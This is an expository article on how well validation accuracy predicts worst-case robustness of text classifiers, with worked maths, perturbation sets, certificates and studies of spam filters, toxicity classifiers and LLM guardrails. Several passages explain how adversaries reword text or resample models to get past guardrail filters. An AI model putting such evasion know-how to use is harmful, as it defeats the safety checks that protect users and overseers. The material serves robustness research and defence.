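# Validation accuracy and worst-case robustness in text classifiers

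## Text classifiers, their test scores and the changes an adversary may make

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) include sentiment analysis (such as deciding whether a film review is favourable), spam detection, and identifying the language or author of a document. Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive comments. Chatbot companies use guardrail classifiers to screen a language model's prompts or outputs for harmful content, and some schools and publishers use detectors that estimate whether a machine wrote a passage.

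Developers usually judge a classifier by running it on labelled examples held out of its training. A high score means that the classifier works well on ordinary text of the same kind. But someone who wants to get a particular text past the classifier can rewrite it until it passes. Researchers in robust text classification study how well the score predicts performance on such rewritten texts, and what they can prove about that performance.

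### From text to label

Jurafsky and Martin work through one short film review by hand. The reviewer calls the film hokey and its writing second-rate, then praises the cast and the music. The first step is to split the review into tokens, here words and punctuation marks, of which it has 66. The second step turns the tokens into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This small classifier uses six: the count of words that appear on a list of positive words (3), the count from a negative list (2), whether the word "no" occurs (1), the count of first- and second-person pronouns (3), whether there is an exclamation mark (0), and the natural logarithm of the token count (4.19). Each number has a weight, which in practice comes from training, and the score z is the weighted sum plus a constant:

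z = 2.5·3 − 5.0·2 − 1.2·1 + 0.5·3 + 2.0·0 + 0.7·4.19 + 0.1 = 0.833

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. For this review it gives 0.70, the estimated probability that the review is favourable. This is above 0.5, so the classifier labels the review "positive".

The cut-off of 0.5, called the threshold, is a choice. In Google's machine-learning course, the page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 both go to the spam folder, and with a threshold of 0.95 only the first does.

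Neural networks follow the same steps, with more computation between the text and the score. One model in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts by representing each word of a film review as a vector of 300 numbers. It transforms these vectors, averages them, and passes the average through a small network that produces a single score. Averaging discards the order of the words. Encoders such as BERT, the most widely used model of its type according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft, account for context by computing a new vector for every token from the entire text (lecture slides, *Masked Language Models*). A last layer turns the result into a score for each category.

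A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its label changes. In the film-review example, these points are the six-number vectors for which z = 0, and they form a flat surface. Raising the threshold to 0.95 moves that surface to z = 2.94. A neural network's boundary bends in ways that no short formula describes. Actual texts occupy only scattered points in the space the boundary divides, and some lie very near it.

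### What the test scores measure

Validation accuracy is the share of held-out, unaltered examples that a classifier labels correctly. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual procedure, in which developers train a classifier on one portion of the labelled data, tune it on a second (the development set), and test the finished version on a third that was not used in training or tuning.

Suppose that the developers of a filter for harmful prompts test it on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless texts. It flags 95% of the harmful ones, which is its detection rate, and 1% of the harmless ones, which is its false-alarm rate. A confusion matrix sets out the four outcomes:

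| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The filter labels 950 + 8,910 = 9,860 of the 10,000 texts correctly, so its accuracy is 98.6%. It lets 50 harmful texts through and stops 90 harmless ones. Most of the correct labels are for harmless texts, which are plentiful and easy to classify. A filter that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on this test. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, with a million social-media posts of which only 100 are about a certain pie company. A program that labels every post "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of those 100 posts.

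Accuracy also changes with the mix of texts. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, cites a user who logged his own email for a month and found that the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. A filter with the rates in the table above would have scored 97.7% on the day with the least spam and 95.4% on the day with the most. Fawcett also called accuracy a misleading way to judge spam filters because a missed spam message is a small irritation, while losing a legitimate message can be serious. The organisers of a 2003 data-mining contest required a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, but he points out that they gave no reason for that figure.

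All these rates are for one threshold, and Google warns that they change with it. A higher threshold generally produces fewer false alarms and fewer detections. Evaluators plot this trade-off as a ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar). Each threshold is one point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches two of the harmful texts and flags one harmless text. At 0.7, it catches the same two and flags no harmless texts. At 0.35, it catches all three harmful texts and flags one harmless text.

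The area under this curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the small example, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC covers every threshold, including those with too many false alarms for any real use, so a filter can have a high AUC and still miss many harmful texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

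### Spam and the first adversaries

These scores all come from texts written without the classifier in mind. The assumption that writers ignore the classifier first failed publicly in spam filtering. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) lists spam detectors among the first security tools to use machine learning, and therefore among the first to be attacked. In 2003, Fawcett was already describing an arms race in which senders disguised suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. Around 2005, some senders moved the message into an attached image, where a text classifier couldn't read it.

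Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a formal problem. Learning methods generally assume that the source of the data is independent of what the classifier does. Dalvi and colleagues argue that methods for drifting data do not fix this, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. They instead modelled a game in which one player trains a filter and the other holds spam messages. The second player loses something for each change to a message and gains something whenever a message gets through.

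Their filter was naive Bayes, which treats each feature of a message (the presence of a word, for instance) as a separate piece of evidence. For each feature, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds these logarithms to a term for how common spam is overall, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. To get a flagged message through, the adversary has to bring the total down to the threshold. The adversary looks for the changes that do this with the least loss, and makes them only if the loss is smaller than the gain. Changes can involve a loss because they may make the message worse at selling, and a spammer gains nothing from delivering a message that no longer sells anything.

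In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the beginning of the field to this work and the papers by Lowd and Meek that soon followed. These early papers showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could defeat a linear filter and leave the message readable. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, and their evidence is persuasive. Many researchers use that date because the first studies of image-recognition networks that fail on imperceptibly altered pictures drew wide attention then. Spam filters can still be defeated by small changes. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports work in which adding one word significantly reduced the accuracy of standard filters.

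Guardrail classifiers and detectors of AI-written text face this problem today. If a guardrail blocks a request, the user can reword it and try again. Someone who wants to hide a chatbot's part in writing an essay can edit the essay. Both people's changes are limited much as a spammer's are, because the reworded prompt must still get the wanted answer from the language model and the edited essay must still be worth handing in.

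### The perturbation set

An adversarial input is a text that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. Changing one word can be enough. If someone replaces one of the film review's three positive words with a synonym that is missing from the list, the count falls from 3 to 2, the score from 0.833 to −1.667, and the estimated probability from 0.70 to 0.16. The classifier now labels the review "negative", although a human reader would hardly notice the change.

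Whether a classifier withstands such changes depends on which ones the adversary may make. A claim about robustness always refers to a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of a text that the adversary is assumed to be able to submit. Researchers have used several kinds of perturbation set, and the table applies the common ones to the sentence "The plot is thin and the jokes are tired." The counts include the original and assume a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The synonym row assumes five options for each of the four content words.

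| Allowed change | One member of the set | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| One letter replaced | The plot is thin and the jokes are tiled. | 801 |
| Words swapped for listed synonyms | The story is thin and the gags are tired. | 625 |
| Any two words replaced | The plot is thin and our jokes were tired. | about 9 × 10^10 |
| Edit distance of at most two words | The plot is very thin and jokes are tired. | about 4 × 10^11 |
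| Six words appended | The plot is thin and the jokes are tired. We saw it on a Tuesday. | about 1.6 × 10^28 |
| Paraphrase | There is hardly any story, and the humour feels worn out. | no definite number |

Character edits stand for typing errors and deliberate misspellings. They are easy to define, and readers usually see through them.

For synonym substitution, Jia and colleagues give each position i in a text x its own list of allowed words, S(x, i), which includes the original word. The perturbation set contains every text whose i-th word comes from S(x, i) for every i, so its size is the product of the lengths of the lists. The lists build on earlier work that takes a word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors designed to keep antonyms far apart, and discards any substitute that makes the text much less probable according to a language model. That earlier work recalculated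 the options after each swap, so one change could make another possible or rule it out. Jia and colleagues objected that this makes the set hard to define. *SAFER* (2020) adds to the synonym model a limit of R on how many of the text's L words the adversary may change.

If the adversary may replace any k tokens with any others, no synonym list is needed. The set of allowed texts becomes simpler to describe and much larger, but it also includes "The plot is clever and the jokes are fresh", whose correct label is the opposite of the original's. Researchers call the number of replaced positions the Hamming distance. A set defined this way contains no texts of a different length.

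Perturbation sets based on edit distance also include texts with inserted or deleted words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) defines an edit as the deletion, insertion or substitution of one token, and the edit distance between two texts as the least number of edits that turns one into the other. Its perturbation set contains every text within r edits of the original. The paper gives the example of a spam message into which an attack program had inserted two words. The altered message is at edit distance 2 from the original, but no set of word substitutions contains it, however long the synonym list. The definition also depends on what counts as a token, and Huang and colleagues use words separated by spaces, whatever units the classifier works with internally.

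An appended suffix is a special case of insertion in which the adversary adds text only at the end, often a good deal of it, so a small limit on edit distance will not cover it. Paraphrase fits none of these schemes. The paraphrase in the table is nine edits away from a nine-word sentence, as far as many unrelated sentences would be, but it is closer in meaning to the original than any other sentence there, except perhaps the one with synonyms. Nobody can list all the paraphrases of a text, so the set of them has no definite boundary.

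### Why text has no small ball

The changes an adversary may make are easier to define for images than for text. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) compares the two. For an image x, the adversary may usually choose any image x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where the bars measure the total or the largest change in the pixel values. This set is a ball of radius ε. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so a researcher can pick an ε at which people see no difference, and every image in the ball then has the same correct label.

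Text is discrete, so the smallest possible change to it adds, removes or replaces a whole character, which a reader can see. A few changes can still alter the meaning greatly, since inserting one "not" can reverse a sentence. Changes can also alter the length of a text, whereas an image classifier normally takes a fixed number of pixels.

The mathematics used for images can be applied to text by drawing a ball around the vector that a network assigns to a word. But almost every point in such a ball corresponds to no word, so an adversary who can only submit text cannot reach it, and a good synonym may lie outside the ball. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore replace the norm with a distance function that the researcher has to supply, such as a measure of similar meaning combined with a measure of similar fluency. The meaning of a later robustness figure depends largely on which function the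 researcher chooses.

### Why nobody can check every version

We can test a finite set of texts by running the classifier on every member. A computer can check the 625 synonym versions of the sentence about the thin plot immediately. But the number of versions multiplies with each replaceable word. A text with 20 replaceable words and five options for each has 5^20 versions, or about 9.5 × 10^13. At 10,000 texts a second, checking them would take about 300 years.

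A limit on the number of changed words helps only when it is small. If the adversary may change at most three of the 20 words, there are 76,081 versions. At five words there are about 17 million, and the count continues to rise steeply with R, so *SAFER* rules out enumeration as a general method. Real documents are also longer. Using their synonym lists, Jia and colleagues calculated that the film reviews in the widely used IMDB collection have a median of 10^31 versions and a maximum of 10^271. Sets defined by edit distance are similarly large with far fewer changes. On news articles averaging 385 words, the sets for which Huang and colleagues could give a guarantee had a median radius of eight edits and a median size of more than 10^54 texts.

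Sampling the possible changes at random can badly overstate a classifier's robustness. Kuleshov and colleagues measured the accuracy of several classifiers on original texts, on randomly altered texts, and on texts with alterations that a search program had chosen to cause errors. The chosen alterations replaced about a tenth of the words on average. On a public collection of spam and legitimate email, a naive Bayes filter scored 97.1% on the originals and 97.7% after random changes, but 15.1% after chosen ones. For an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes words in sequence, the three figures were 99.1%, 98.6% and 39.8%. Human raters classified the original and deliberately altered texts about equally well, so the drop does not seem to come from a loss of meaning. The search covered only a small part of the allowed changes to each text, so an adversary may be able to reduce accuracy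 further.

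## What validation accuracy says about worst-case error

Validation accuracy gives an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy but no lower bound. Both facts have short proofs, which start from formulas for the two kinds of error.

### Ordinary error and worst-case error

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier f gives to a text x, y for the correct label, and B(x) for the perturbation set of x. Draw a labelled text at random from the source that the classifier is meant for. The ordinary error is the probability that the classifier mislabels the text as it stands:

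err(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

The worst-case error is the probability that the classifier mislabels at least one text in the perturbation set:

werr(f) = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) ]

Robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case error, or 1 − werr(f). On a finite test set, these quantities are shares of the texts rather than probabilities. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 1,000 test texts, and 400 of the other 980 have at least one altered version that it mislabels. Its ordinary error is 2%, its worst-case error is 42% and its robust accuracy is 58%. A text with one mislabeled version among 10^31 counts as a failure just as much as a text whose versions are all mislabeled, because the adversary needs only one.

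The ordinary error, err(f), never exceeds the worst-case error, werr(f). An adversary can always submit a text unaltered, so B(x) contains x, and any text that the classifier mislabels counts towards both errors. The two are equal only when the classifier gives each text that it labels correctly the same label throughout its perturbation set. By the same reasoning, enlarging the perturbation sets can raise the worst-case error but never lower it.

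The formula for worst-case error also assumes that y is the correct label for everything in B(x). This assumption fails for perturbation sets that allow any two words to change, and the formula then counts a perfect classifier's correct label changes as errors. A high worst-case error indicates a fault in the classifier only if the perturbation set preserves the meaning of the text.

### A perfect score with no robustness

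Suppose that in the previous section's test of 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless texts, the word "counterfeit" appears exactly once in every harmful text and in none of the harmless ones. A filter that flags a text if and only if it contains that word has a validation accuracy of 100%, a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms. Now suppose the adversary can replace one word in each text with a listed synonym, and "fake" is listed for "counterfeit". The adversary can then get every harmful text past the filter, so the worst-case miss rate is 100%.

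If only the senders of harmful texts alter them, the worst-case error over the whole test is 10%, because nine-tenths of the texts are harmless. If any text can be altered, it can reach 100%. A classifier could correctly label every text that ordinary writers produce and mislabel all others. Its ordinary error would be 0%, but its worst-case error would be 100% as long as each text had at least one altered version that no ordinary writer would produce. A classifier that behaves this way on only some of the texts can have any worst-case error in between. Validation accuracy alone therefore cannot provide a useful upper limit on the gap between ordinary and worst-case error.

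That second classifier is contrived, but a validation test could not distinguish it from an excellent one, because the two differ only on texts that the test leaves out. To bound the gap between validation error and worst-case error, we need an assumption or a proof about how the classifier treats those texts.

### Four error rates for one filter

People often quote one kind of error rate as though it were another. The table gives four miss rates for the "counterfeit" filter, assuming that each harmful text has 20 words and that any change replaces one of them.

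| Quantity | Texts that the filter labels | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error on new samples | More unaltered texts from the same source | Close to 0% |
| Error after a shift in the data | Texts from another source, where 30% of the harmful ones lack the word | 30% |
| Error under random changes | Texts with one word replaced at random | 5% |
| Worst-case error | The worst version of each text | 100% |

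The 5% comes from the 1-in-20 chance that the random change hits the word that matters. Error under random changes can't exceed worst-case error if the changes stay inside the perturbation set. It can even be lower than ordinary error, as it was for Kuleshov and colleagues' naive Bayes spam filter.

Random testing does limit the worst case when the perturbation sets are small. Suppose that each set has N members and that the tester picks one at random, each with the same probability. If a text has any bad version, the tester hits one with a probability of at least 1/N. Averaging over texts gives

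werr(f) ≤ N × (error under random changes)

A random error of 0.1% would limit the worst-case error to 62.5% for the 625 synonym versions of the sentence about the thin plot. A typical film review has 10^31 versions, so the random error would have to be below 10^−31 for the limit to be useful, which no test could measure. The same small share of errors can lie close to nearly all texts or to very few, depending on the geometry of the input space.

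The error rate after a shift in the data has no fixed relation to the other three rates, because the new texts may be easier or harder than the old ones. Worst-case error covers a shift only if each new text is an allowed version of an old one, and texts on a new subject or in a new style usually are not.

Guardrail classifiers can be much less accurate on new prompts than on published ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new prompts. The purpose of the new prompts was less explicit than that of most of the published ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Among the nine models with separate figures for the two sets, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B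 had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

The mix of prompts also changed, which makes some of these drops misleading. Harmless prompts made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones, so it was bound to score worse on a set that was nearly all harmful. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear change. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the same calculation gives a fall from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. That drop is real, since it far exceeds the new set's margin of error of 8.2 points either way.

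Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, but concedes that the results can't prove it, since the new prompts may have been harder. Either way, 33.8% is not a worst case, because every model received the same fixed list of prompts and nobody looked for versions of them that would defeat a particular model. Since robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B's robust accuracy on those 145 prompts is at most 33.8% and could be far lower.

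### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

Because nobody can check every version of a long text, researchers usually estimate robust accuracy with a search program that looks for altered versions the classifier mislabels. When the search succeeds, it proves that the classifier is not robust on that text. When it fails, there may be no bad version, or the program may have missed it. The share of texts that survive the search is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate works from the other side: it proves that no bad version exists, but a method that fails to produce one has not shown that the classifier can be fooled. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound:

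certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ validation accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly. For 300 of those, a search finds an altered version that the classifier mislabels, and for 350 of the other 500, a certificate proves that no allowed change alters the label. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 50%, because 150 reviews remain undecided. A better search or a better proof could settle them.

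When texts are short and few changes are allowed, a computer can check every version and show how loose the upper bound is. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* for small neural networks that classify single sentences from film reviews. The adversary could make up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard, which gave some sentences more than 1.4 million versions. The table gives the percentage of sentences that the networks classified correctly.

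| Training | Unaltered sentences | Versions found by a search | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typing errors added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| With typing errors chosen to cause mistakes | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |

The last column is the true robust accuracy. Training on chosen errors raised robust accuracy by 38 points as measured by the search, but the true gain was less than 16. Validation accuracy barely changed, so it would not have revealed either gain. For example, the search failed to change the label of "you 've seen them a million times", but the exhaustive check found that misspelling "seen" as "sern" changed it.

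A loose upper bound can also put classifiers in the wrong order. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained another network specifically to make its robustness provable, and it scored 73.1% under both the search and the exhaustive check. It was slightly worse than the network trained on chosen errors according to the search, but nearly three times as robust according to the exhaustive check.

The search came much closer to the true worst-case accuracy when each sentence had fewer versions. With synonym substitutions on the same collection, no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, and the ordinary network's accuracy was 71.3% under the search and 69.8% in the true worst case. These were shallow networks and a search method from 2018, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to current systems. Nobody can check this for a large network and a long document, because the true worst-case accuracy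 can't be computed there.

Some defences make the upper bound looser without making the classifier much safer. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a strong search to test defences for language models. Measured robustness fell to near zero for most defences that involved no randomness, but stayed above 60% for those that randomly altered each input. They doubt the second result because the allowed changes were so large that they expect true robustness to be low. A search improves a text by comparing the results of small changes, and random noise hides which changes helped. Chen and colleagues conclude that such defences also need a proven lower bound.

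### Steady accuracy and changing robustness

A study of toxicity classifiers gives reason to doubt that validation accuracy usually rises and falls with robustness, which might still have made it a useful guide. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained two neural networks, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, and Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people. A search program then altered words in the test texts until the classifiers mislabelled them.

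All four classifiers had an accuracy of about 0% on the altered texts, compared with 78% to 86% on unaltered ones. The altered set appears to contain only texts on which the search succeeded, so the 0% figure does not show that an adversary can get every text through. The search succeeded on 60.8% of 7,400 texts for RoBERTa on ToxiGen and on 32.6% for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, which are still bad results for a filter.

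Robustness can improve with little change in validation accuracy. Furniturewala and Zubiaga then gave the classifiers ten epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training, or training on inputs altered to cause errors. They measured accuracy on unaltered and altered texts after each epoch. For RoBERTa on ToxiGen, accuracy on unaltered texts stayed between 86.2% and 87.3% throughout, while accuracy on altered texts rose from 22.9% after the first epoch to 34.4% after the third and 38.7% after the ninth.

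Robustness can also collapse while accuracy on unaltered texts barely changes. Between the third and fourth epochs of training BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy on unaltered texts slipped from 94.96% to 94.63%, while accuracy on altered texts fell from 42.7% to 10.9%. A developer who checked only the unaltered texts would have had little reason to prefer the earlier version.

The ToxiGen percentages for altered texts are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests a test on about 450 texts. With a sample that small, differences of two or three points between epochs may be due to chance, but a rise from 23% to 39% is too large for that. Even the best figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy for those texts, since other alterations might fool the retrained classifier.

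### What a finite test supports

So far, the calculations have treated a test score as if it were the true rate. A test of limited size leaves some doubt even about ordinary error, and the doubt matters most for filters that seem never to fail. Suppose that a filter flags all n harmful texts in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the texts are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

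(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A filter that misses none of 1,000 harmful texts may still have a miss rate of up to about 0.3%. The harmless texts in the test don't count towards n. To support a claim of at most one miss in a million, the developers would need to test the filter on about three million harmful texts and find no misses. Those texts would all have to come from the source that the filter will face in use, and none could have been used to build it.

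The rule also applies to worst-case error if someone can establish for each text whether any version of it fools the classifier. If certificates covered all of 1,000 correctly labelled test texts, the worst-case error on that source would be at most about 0.3%, again at 95% confidence. Certificates are hard to obtain, and without them a tester usually can't establish that any given text has no version that fools the classifier.

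### Many attempts

A low miss rate gives little protection against someone who can try many times. If a filter misses 0.1% of harmful texts, the chance that it catches all of 1,000 independent ones is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 63%. At a miss rate of 0.3%, which a test with no misses on 1,000 texts can't rule out, that chance rises to about 95%.

Most classifiers give the same text the same label every time, so repeated attempts to cause an error must use different texts. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so repeating the same request can be enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request,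 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of the models also depended on the number of answers. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% with one answer per request, but reached 63.9% after 10,000.

Averages hide another difference, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, express with two formulas. Let p_i be the probability that query i produces a failure. The chance of at least one failure over n queries is

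1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

and the risk from the worst single query is the largest of the p_i. Take 1,000 queries that each fail with probability 0.05%. The chance of at least one failure is 39%, and the worst query is no worse than the rest. Now let 999 of them never fail and the last one fail half the time. The average is the same, and the chance of at least one failure is 50%, but anyone who finds the bad query can expect it to work on every second try.

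Jones and colleagues used these quantities to separate the effect of scale from the effect of a shift in the data. Even if the queries a model receives in use come from the same source as the test queries, there are far more of them, so the worst one will probably be worse than any in the test. They estimated p_i for each test query, fitted a curve to the ten highest values, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests came within a factor of ten of the true value.

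None of this measures worst-case error. The 63% applies to 1,000 texts drawn at random by someone who does not learn from earlier attempts. Jones and colleagues also assumed adversaries who do not adapt, and their "worst query" is the worst in a random sample. An adversary who studies the filter can choose what to submit. Random one-word changes get past the "counterfeit" filter about once in 20 tries, while a change based on knowledge of the filter succeeds on the first try.

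### An early test with human adversaries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, compared random sampling with deliberate search on the same classifier. Their system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The filter was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a BERT-type neural network. They set the threshold low, at a score of about 0.002, and accepted that the filter would also block about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

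In a test on 100,033 new snippets (each a story excerpt plus its continuation), the first version of the filter missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. That is a miss rate of 0.08%, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be up to about 0.26%. Someone reading random snippets at ten seconds each would need roughly 140 hours to find one miss. Paid testers trying to fool the filter needed 20 minutes on average, or 13 with the help of a software tool.

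Ziegler and colleagues then trained the filter on the failures the testers had found. The time needed to find a new failure rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it. On the random test, the retrained filter again missed two of the 2,447. The four versions they compared each missed two or three, so the test couldn't distinguish between filters even when one took twice as much effort to defeat as another. They noted that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure such reliable classifiers.

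The testers' times depend on who is looking and how hard, so they don't measure the worst case either. Many of the failures the testers submitted were borderline, and the researchers found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves. Ziegler and colleagues also placed no limit on how the testers could write their snippets, so there was no perturbation set to check or certify. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, later wrote that it had hoped for a system that never produced an injurious continuation, as far as Redwood could tell, and that the project had fallen well short.

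## Why rare errors can lie close to most inputs

Ziegler and colleagues' filter missed fewer than one injurious snippet in a thousand, yet people trying to fool it needed only 20 minutes on average. One explanation comes from a phenomenon in probability theory called concentration of measure. In a space with many dimensions, a set that holds a tiny share of the points can still be close to almost all the others. If a classifier's errors form such a set, most inputs lie near an error although very few are errors themselves.

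### The argument for independent tokens

Let E be the set of all texts that a classifier mislabels. Its probability, μ, is the classifier's ordinary error. The distance d(x) from a text x to E is the smallest number of token replacements that turns x into a member of E, so it is 0 for texts already in E. A text is vulnerable to k replacements if d(x) is at most k. Besides these definitions, the argument needs a premise about the source of the texts, namely that even a set as small as E is within a few replacements of almost every text.

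A run of 200 fair coin tosses meets this premise. The number of heads is usually close to 100, because heads and tails largely cancel out. Only about 1% of runs have 83 heads or fewer, but changing 17 heads to tails is enough to turn a typical run, with 100 heads, into one of them.

The premise also holds for texts of n tokens if the source picks each token independently of the rest. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, state for any quantity that depends on n independent choices and changes by at most 1 when one of them changes. The probability that such a quantity falls b or more below its mean is at most

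e^(−2b²/n)

The distance d(x) qualifies, since replacing one token brings a text at most one step closer to E or takes it one step further away. Let a be the mean distance, and set b = a. Falling a below the mean is the same as having a distance of 0, which happens with probability μ. Therefore

μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and so a ≤ √(n · ln(1/μ) / 2)

With n = 200 and an error rate of 1%, ln(1/μ) is about 4.61, and the mean distance to an error is at most 21.5 replacements. By the same inequality, at most 1% of texts have a distance that exceeds the mean by 21.5 or more, so at least 99% have an error within 43 replacements.

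Reducing the error rate does little to raise this bound, because μ enters only through the square root of a logarithm. An error of one in a million, 10,000 times rarer, raises the bound on the mean from 21.5 to about 37. Doubling it to 43 takes an error of one in 100 million. Length has more influence. The number of replacements grows with the square root of n, so it becomes a smaller and smaller part of the text:

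| Tokens in the text | Bound on the mean distance, 1% error | As a share of the text | Bound on the mean distance, error of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.8 | 34% | 11.8 |
| 200 | 21.5 | 11% | 37.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.9 | 3.4% | 117.5 |
| 20,000 | 214.6 | 1.1% | 371.7 |

These are upper limits on the distance, so they cover the case where errors are packed together as tightly as possible. Scattered errors lie much closer to most inputs. If the errors were a random 1% of all possible sequences of 200 coin tosses, about 87% of sequences would differ from an error in just one toss.

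### Proofs for bits, spheres and images

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied the coin-toss case, where every string of n bits is equally likely. Their proof covers any classifier and any way of assigning the correct labels. It uses a known theorem that, among sets of a given size, those such as "83 heads or fewer in 200 tosses" grow the least when every string within a given distance is added. For a classifier with 1% error, when n is large, half of all strings have an error within 1.17√n changes and 99% have one within 2.34√n, or 16.5 and 33 changes for n = 200. The limits they proved for every n are looser, at 1.52√n and 3.04√n, or 21.5 and 43 changes for n = 200, the same as for tokens.

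Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the result to any space in which nearly all inputs lie close to any large set. Suppose all but 0.5% of inputs lie within b changes of any set with a probability of at least one half. Then a classifier with 1% error has an error within b changes of more than half of all inputs. Otherwise, the inputs further than b from every error would have a probability of at least one half, and all but 0.5% of inputs would lie within b changes of them. But no error does, and errors make up 1% of inputs. Applying the condition again to the half within b changes of an error shows that all but 0.5% of inputs lie within 2b changes of one. Texts of n independently drawn words meet the condition, whatever the vocabulary, with b proportional to √n. According to *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), an algorithm can find these nearby errors in time polynomial in n,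 unless the error rate is negligible.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), tested how real networks compare with such a limit. The networks had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the mean distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate on the inner sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For n = 500, this bound is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million.

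One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. But a search found errors on the inner sphere at a mean distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on various amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate, so only reducing the number of errors could have made these networks much more robust.

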